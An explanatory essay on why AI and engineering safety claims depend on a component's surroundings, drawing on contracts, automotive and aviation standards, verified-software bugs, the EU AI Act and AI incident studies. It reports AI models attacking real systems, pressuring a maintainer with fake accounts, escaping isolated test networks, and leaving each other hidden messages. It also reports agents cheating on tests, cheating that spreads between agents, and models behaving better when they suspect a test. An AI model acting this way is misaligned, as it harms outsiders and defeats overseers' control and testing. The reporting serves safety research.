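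Seventeen of them came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Restricting a model to internal use would not prevent such an incident, since this one happened during an internal test.

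If AISI had sealed the network, the same commands would have reached only a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a similar problem in four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A copy in a properly sealed test would have begun with the same weights and instructions, but the two runs would then have diverged, because a real server and a simulated one send back different replies. Each reply becomes part of the model's next input, so the agent and its surroundings form a closed loop, as ACAS Xu and its aircraft do.

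### Replaying the incident

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments. They relied on the summaries that models routinely write during long tasks. When the text of a task grows too long for a model to handle, the model summarises it and continues from the summary.

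The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words, such as "persona" for a real person, and restarted the task without an internet connection. Another program made up a realistic reply to each command. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules of the test.

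With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But when it was left to do the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

The original incident involved a real maintainer, but the replays did not. A model can respond only to what reaches its input, so this difference could not affect what Mythos 5 did, although it did affect who could get hurt. Cutting the connection therefore made the situation safer without making the model less inclined to attack, much as packing protects a glass without making it less fragile. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

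The replays also show why questioning a model is a poor substitute for watching it work. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never continued it. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Still, a disposition to answer a question correctly is different from a disposition to act on the answer, and a tester who checks only the answers may miss a disposition to act dangerously.

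### Two scores of zero

To find out whether the incident was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, with each model attempting every challenge at least twice. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they held back in the other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
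|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harm or rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harm or rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harm or rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harm or rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harm or rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. Its score therefore depends partly on the challenges, just as the Therac-20's clean record depended on the protective circuits in Chicago.

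Opus 5.5 held back mainly because an attack would be harmful or against the rules, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. If that suspicion restrained them, they might behave worse in real work that gave no hint of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to this. Lewis's live wire loses its power to electrocute when somebody touches it, so testing it by touch would be misleading. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test is misleading for a simpler reason: the test and the job supply different stimuli.

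GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret too. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the replies it was getting were fabricated. It may behave differently when the replies are genuine, although the attacks violated its instructions either way. The researchers also caution that they studied only security challenges, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

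### The same model alone and in a team

New information about the surroundings barely changed what Mythos 5 did in the AISI replays, but what other agents had done made a very large difference to behavior in experiments on cheating.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent would fail the faulty test or report it, so any agent that passed it by forbidden means had cheated.

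Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, registering the plan for each experiment in advance. An agent here means one session that submitted work, and sessions are counted again in each round. About four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, but only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared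 with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

It would be a mistake to credit teammates with the whole rise from 7% to 94%, because the instructions changed as well. Another experiment isolates their influence better by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record. These are the proportions of agents that cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
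| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Opus 5.5 was different again. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

A cheat in the record might work as permission or as a demonstration of how to cheat, and Vaid found evidence of both. Cheating fell from 96% to a still high 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, although the code shown was the same. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

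Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and language models made the final decision on what counted as cheating. The experiments included only one Anthropic model. Vaid mentions another study in which an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

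### Did the example trigger a disposition or create one?

A teammate's cheat might have triggered a disposition the agents already had or given them a new one. Which of these happened depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent.

If the object is the weights, Vaid's experiments did not change it. The weights fix a response function from any text to the probabilities of its continuations, and this function is the same for a copy working alone as for a copy in a team. The cheat is then a stimulus, and even the lone copy was disposed to cheat *when its input includes an accepted cheat*. This does not contradict the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis. But someone who tested only lone copies would never have discovered that disposition. Weights are also just a file, which does nothing until a computer runs it on some text.

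The object could also be defined as the weights together with the text the model is working from. An agent that has read about the cheat is then no longer a duplicate of one that has read only honest work, because the text describing the cheat is part of the object. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. On this definition, the example changed the agent's disposition, as freezing makes water brittle.

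The change mostly disappeared when the text was removed. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Somebody running such agents could therefore undo most of the damage by starting a new conversation, without retraining. Cheating also does not always carry over. In a separate experiment with large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

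The boundary could also include the whole agent, with its tools, accounts and files. The shared record was a file that each agent could open before submitting its work. Two agents about to open it could have the same weights and the same text so far, while the first agent's file contains an accepted cheat and the second's contains only honest work. If the file is outside the boundary, the agents are duplicates, but the first is far more likely to cheat on its current job. That is an extrinsic disposition, like the key's power to open a door whose lock somebody may have changed. If the file is inside the boundary, the agents were never duplicates, and the disposition may be intrinsic.

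Where to draw the boundary of the system depends on the claim. A claim about what a model will write can cover just the weights and the input text, as long as it specifies that text. A claim about who will get hurt must also cover whatever carries out the model's commands, or state it as a condition. In the AISI incident, that included the internet connection. It also matters who controls each part. A developer trains the weights, but the business that deploys the model usually writes its instructions and decides which files and accounts it can use, and other agents may write much of what it reads.

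A disposition can also belong jointly to a network of agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 11% of the others cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30% three rounds later. The number of agents alone did not cause this, because only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. The tendency to spread cheating is a disposition of the network as a whole, and it can be weakened without changing any agent's weights. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after the same three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

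## Approving a part before its surroundings are known

A company that makes chips for car brakes may sell the same chip to ten carmakers, and some of their cars may not exist yet when an assessor examines the chip. Developers of language models similarly test a model before thousands of businesses decide what to connect it to. Older industries deal with this by approving a part under stated conditions and leaving the installer to check that those conditions hold.

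### What a contract covers

Computer scientists call this kind of conditional approval a contract. It consists of an assumption *A* about the surroundings and a guarantee *G* about what will happen if *A* is true. Let *M* ∥ *E* stand for component *M* working in environment *E*. Then:

*M* meets (*A*, *G*) if and only if, for every *E* that satisfies *A*, *M* ∥ *E* satisfies *G*.

The drone's height controller, for example, meets the contract in which *A* is "*b*, the strength of the drone's response to a command, stays between 0.9 and 1.2" and *G* is "the height error shrinks by at least a fifth at each step". A conclusion about an actual drone needs another premise:

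1. The controller meets (*A*, *G*).
2. This drone satisfies *A*.
3. Therefore, on this drone, the error shrinks by at least a fifth at each step.

Nobody could establish line 2 by examining the controller. If the owner removes a heavy camera and *b* rises to 1.4, line 1 is still true, but the error grows. Line 3 does not guarantee safety, since a drone that holds its height perfectly can still fly into a crane. To infer safety from *G*, somebody has to show that nothing else in the situation will cause harm.

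Exact copies of a component always meet the same contracts, so meeting a contract is intrinsic, like having a certain response function. But a contract becomes easier to meet as its assumption *A* excludes more environments. If no environment satisfies *A*, every component meets the contract, because there is no environment in which it could fail. A manufacturer could obtain a valid but nearly useless certificate by assuming an operator who never makes a typing mistake. Engineers can replace a part and keep the old argument for the system's safety if the new part's contract requires no more of its surroundings and guarantees no less.

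### When two parts rely on each other

The surroundings of a part usually include other parts, which have contracts too. Suppose two guards watch a building, and each promises to stay awake if the other does. Both promises hold even if both guards sleep all night, so we can't conclude from them that either guard will stay awake. That conclusion would be circular, because each guard is guaranteed to stay awake only if the other does.

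A small change fixes this. Suppose both guards are awake for the first hour, and each promises to stay awake in any later hour if the other was awake in all the hours before it. If either guard ever fell asleep, there would be an earliest hour in which this happened. Both guards would have been awake in every hour before it, so both would have stayed awake in that hour too, as promised, which is a contradiction. So neither guard falls asleep.

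The repaired argument works only for safety properties in the verifiers' sense, which a part can break only at some definite step. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, illustrate this with two programs that keep copying each other's output, starting from 0. If each output stays at 0 for as long as the other has, both stay at 0 forever. Each output will also become 1 at some time if the other does, but it doesn't follow that either will, and neither does, because each program just copies a 0. The property "it will become 1 at some time" can't be broken at a definite step, because there is always more time left.

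Even valid reasoning of this kind is fragile if something outside the contracts goes wrong. If a fire alarm sends one guard outside and that guard falls asleep in the car park, the other guard's promise no longer requires anything. Ariane 5's main computer was in the same position because its guarantees did not cover the diagnostic data it received.

### A car part without a car

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls parts like the brake chip *safety elements out of context* because the supplier develops them without a particular vehicle in mind.

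This is awkward because the standard's method starts from a whole vehicle. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each failure by how badly it could injure people, how much of the time the vehicle is in situations where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily a driver could keep control. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. For a failure that could kill someone and that few drivers could control, the level is D if the dangerous situation takes up more than a tenth of driving time, and B or lower if it takes up less than a hundredth. Identical chips can therefore need different levels in different cars.

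The supplier has to guess, and the standard's guidance organises the guessing:

1. The supplier assumes a kind of vehicle, a set of safety requirements for the part and a level from A to D.
2. It develops and tests the part against those requirements and writes down its assumptions.
3. The carmaker analyses the hazards of the actual vehicle and compares the results with the supplier's assumptions.
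4. If they don't match, the carmaker changes the vehicle, the supplier changes the part, or the two show that the difference is harmless.

Suppose a supplier designs a parking brake for cars of up to 1,800 kilograms on slopes of up to 20%. Gravity pulls an 1,800-kilogram car down a 20% slope with a force of about 3,460 newtons. A carmaker then wants to use the brake on a 2,400-kilogram electric car, for which the force on the same slope would be about 4,620 newtons. If the brake has no strength to spare, it will hold the heavier car only on slopes of up to about 15%. Testing the brake alone would not reveal this problem, but a clerk could find it in a minute by comparing the car's weight with the supplier's list of assumptions.

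The procedure therefore depends on step 3, because a carmaker that skips it has no reason to believe the guarantee, even if the part's certificate is genuine. The procedure also can't help with an assumption the supplier never thought to write down.

### Reusing software in aircraft

Aviation authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. Under DO-178C, the guidelines most developers of airborne software follow, the amount of evidence a developer must produce depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The same program needs much more evidence if its failure could cause a crash than if its failure would only inconvenience the crew.

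This could force developers to repeat the same work for each aircraft, so in 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Advisory Circular 20-148 on reusable software components, such as an operating system that many equipment makers want to install. The FAA first reviews the component as part of a real project. If the FAA accepts the evidence, later projects can reuse much of that evidence without another full review.

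Under the scheme, the component's developer declares whether its evidence earns full credit, partial credit or none for each objective in the guidelines, and the company that installs the component has to supply the rest. The developer also provides a data sheet that lists the component's functions, limitations, assumptions and known problems. Some evidence rarely transfers. For example, a program's running time on one processor is a poor guide to its running time on another.

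The FAA's scheme has an advantage over an assessment based only on assumed surroundings, because at least one set of surroundings is real when the FAA first accepts the component. This can expose a missing assumption, but only if the assumption matters in the first aircraft. Ariane 4's guidance software, for example, worked well on that rocket but failed when it was reused on Ariane 5.

### Where the bugs were in proved software

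Systems can have bugs even when their developers have mathematical proofs, the strongest evidence that a component meets its contract. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its developers had written proofs that a computer had checked. The team read the code and tested the systems with disrupted network traffic and file operations. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

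None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although the team spent more than eight months looking. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs there, so the proofs had done a difficult job well. The 16 bugs were in the places where the proofs met everything else:

| Location | Bugs | What the bugs undermined |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved program to the network and operating system | 11 | the claim that the surroundings satisfy *A* |
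| Verification tools | 3 | the claim that somebody has proved (*A*, *G*) |
| Specification | 2 | the claim that *G* is what users need |

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a true proof can coexist with a wrong answer. Chapar is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. The algorithm that its developers proved correct assumes a reliable network, but the servers sent each other updates by UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this case:

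1. One user stores "NA" under a certain name, then replaces it with "Request".
2. A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name.
3. The network delivers the "NA" message again, and a server overwrites "Request" with it.
4. A third user reads "Reply", looks for the request and finds "NA".

Verdi's developers made a similar mistake. They assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a user's whole request, so their server could crash when the call returned only part of one. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools were more alarming, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

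The faulty interfaces typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assumed to be correct. The team built a testing tool that focuses on these interfaces and can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the team did not look for bugs in the operating systems or hardware. But the results suggest that after proving a component correct, a developer should next test the code that connects it to its surroundings.

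### An obstacle detector in snow

A network either repeats messages or it doesn't, but surroundings often differ in how *common* a condition is. Suppose a car's obstacle detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 5% in snow. If *s* is the proportion of encounters that happen in snow, its overall miss rate is 0.1% × (1 − *s*) + 5% × *s*:

- In a mild city where 2% of encounters are in snow, it is 0.098% + 0.1%, or about 0.2%.
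- In a northern town where 60% are in snow, it is 0.04% + 3%, or about 3%.

Exact copies of the detector therefore differ by a factor of 15 in how often they miss. If a supplier tested it in the mild city and advertised a miss rate of 0.2%, that figure would be true only for that city. A contract could include the condition, for example by guaranteeing a miss rate below 0.5% where no more than 8% of encounters are in snow. Publishing the two rates separately would be more helpful, because each buyer could then calculate the overall miss rate for their own roads.

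Publishing both rates requires enough tests in snow. Of 10,000 test encounters in the mild city, only about 200 would be in snow, and the detector would miss about 10 of those. It could easily miss 5 or 15 by chance, so the 5% estimate would be rough. Snow also ranges from light flurries to blizzards, so a buyer whose snow is heavier than the supplier's can't rely on the 5%.

Using average miss rates causes a further error when engineers add a backup. Suppose a second detector has the same miss rates as the first, and the two miss obstacles independently in any given weather. For the mild city, an engineer might multiply the overall rates and expect both detectors to miss 0.2% × 0.2%, or 0.0004%, of obstacles. The correct figure is 0.98 × (0.1%)² + 0.02 × (5%)², or about 0.005%, which is 13 times higher because snow makes both detectors worse at the same time.

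A detector that misses an obstacle in snow may be working as designed. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by a malfunction, so carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without one.

### Does a part need a standard to be safe?

All these methods assume that somebody has written down what the part must do and where. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, argues that nobody has done this for language models. Engineers can rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and length of time, then test whether it meets the rating. Testers who attack a language model to see how it fails are exploring, because there is no agreed list of things it must never do or places where it must not be used. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has stated what it is safe for, checked it against a relevant standard and told people not to use it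 for anything else.

A commenter replied with the example of a metal rod that meets a safety standard for use in a car. If nobody had ever written the standard, a car with the same rod would be just as safe, although fitting an unchecked rod would be foolish. The commenter agreed with Manheim's worry but thought it misleading to call every model without a standard unsafe.

The objection is right about the rod. Whether a standard exists is extrinsic to the rod, like whether a particular lock is on a door, but it doesn't change the load at which the rod would bend. Manheim answered that his main point was about people's claims and their confidence in them, and the objection doesn't refute that point. Without a stated load and temperature, "this rod is safe" is hardly definite enough to test. A standard specifies the missing *A* and *G*, but if they are badly chosen, a rod that passes may still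 snap.

AI companies have since written down some of what they will check. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses these using 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With these frameworks, people can hold a company to its commitments, but a hospital couldn't use them to judge whether a model is suitable for summarising patients' notes, which is closer to what Manheim is asking for.

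### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes many of its rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A program that sorts texts by quality is lightly regulated if the provider sells it for ranking restaurant reviews. If the provider sells an exact copy for ranking job applications, it is a "high-risk" system with many more requirements. EU chemicals law, by contrast, classifies a powder by its hazard, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

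An intended purpose works like the assumption in a contract, and a provider could be tempted to make it very narrow. The Act limits this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

The Act also deals with assumptions that stop being true. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider's original assessment did not foresee. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Someone can change a system's purpose without changing its code. For example, an employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for choosing whom to hire takes on the legal duties of a provider.

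A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates these models separately from the systems that businesses build with them. The provider must give those businesses documents that explain what the model can and can't do, much like the data sheet for aircraft software. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider itself must also evaluate the model and reduce the risk. The Act also requires work on each high-risk system built with a model.

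Even upstream risk assessment draws on facts about the surroundings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating the severity and probability of harm from cyber-attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The assessors use market analyses, outside research and monitoring after release, as well as tests of the model.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

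### A mathematical model of the world

For an AI agent that can act almost anywhere, *A* would have to describe a large part of the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three elements:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
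- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The world model plays the role of *A*, so this is a closed-loop proof with a much more ambitious description of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. They allow the model to include probabilities where people are uncertain, and they rank the options from no world model, through learned simulators, to models that human experts have checked.

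In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification will yield strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and Dickson argues that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to prove, say, what a new molecule will do in a human body. The objection is much weaker for narrow tasks. An AI that controls the pumps in a waterworks needs a model of pipes and pressures, and engineers already have good ones. The objection is strongest for the open-ended agents whose safety is hardest to establish in other ways.

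In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider many hypotheses about the world rather than relying on one model, and give each a probability based on the evidence so far. Before the AI acts, a separate program looks for a still-plausible hypothesis under which the action has a high chance of causing harm, and can block the action if it finds one.

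Suppose a hypothesis with 95% probability predicts a 0.1% chance of harm from an action, and another with 5% probability predicts a 40% chance. The average chance of harm is about 2%, which might seem acceptable, but a cautious program would focus on the 40%. However, the mathematics assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered. If the agent's surroundings contain something that no hypothesis includes, such as an unsuspected route to the internet, the program may underestimate the danger and allow the action.

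### From the laboratory to the office to the public

A developer can also approve a model for one set of surroundings at a time. OpenAI described such a procedure on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), there are three stages, and a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next one:

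| Stage | Surroundings | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | isolated computers with no internet access | isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | the model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | many more users and tasks, including users who want to cause harm | the model's own good behaviour, filters and investigation afterwards |

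OpenAI regards letting its staff use a model as a major change in risk, even though no customer can use it yet. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, it runs more tests, including some by outside organisations for the most capable models, and looks again at alarms from staff use.

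During research, the safety claim is roughly that a model will not harm outsiders *while it is cut off from the internet*. That assumption failed twice at OpenAI in 2026. In July, agents that were supposed to be separate left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. They also reached the internet through the service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another agent exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Both failures occurred at the boundary between the isolated computers and something else. Most of the bugs in the proved software were also at its boundaries.

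In the September case, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. This makes the guarantee less dependent on the first assumption, because the system checks whether that assumption still holds and stops the job if it doesn't. However, the guarantee now also depends on the monitor detecting the access in time.

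Later stages don't always put a model in more dangerous surroundings. OpenAI points out that researchers sometimes use a model on a larger scale than any customer would, such as by running 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. Good behaviour at one stage may also be poor evidence about the next, because employees who ask for help with their code will rarely discover how a model responds to a determined criminal.

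A company that doubts whether a model is safe to release could stop at the second stage and keep it for its own staff. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models.

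Keeping a model internal makes it safer in one respect, because criminals can't get access to misuse it. But it may have access to more sensitive systems, and to people in more sensitive roles, than it would at a typical customer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A model that writes a company's code could leave a flaw in software that other people later rely on.

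Rules differ on whether internal use needs safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, regardless of deployment plans. The EU AI Act is more lenient. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction exempts a company's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

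In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error, on their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Unlike the supplier of the parking brake, who knew to write down weight and slope, the developer of a new model may not know which features of its surroundings will matter.
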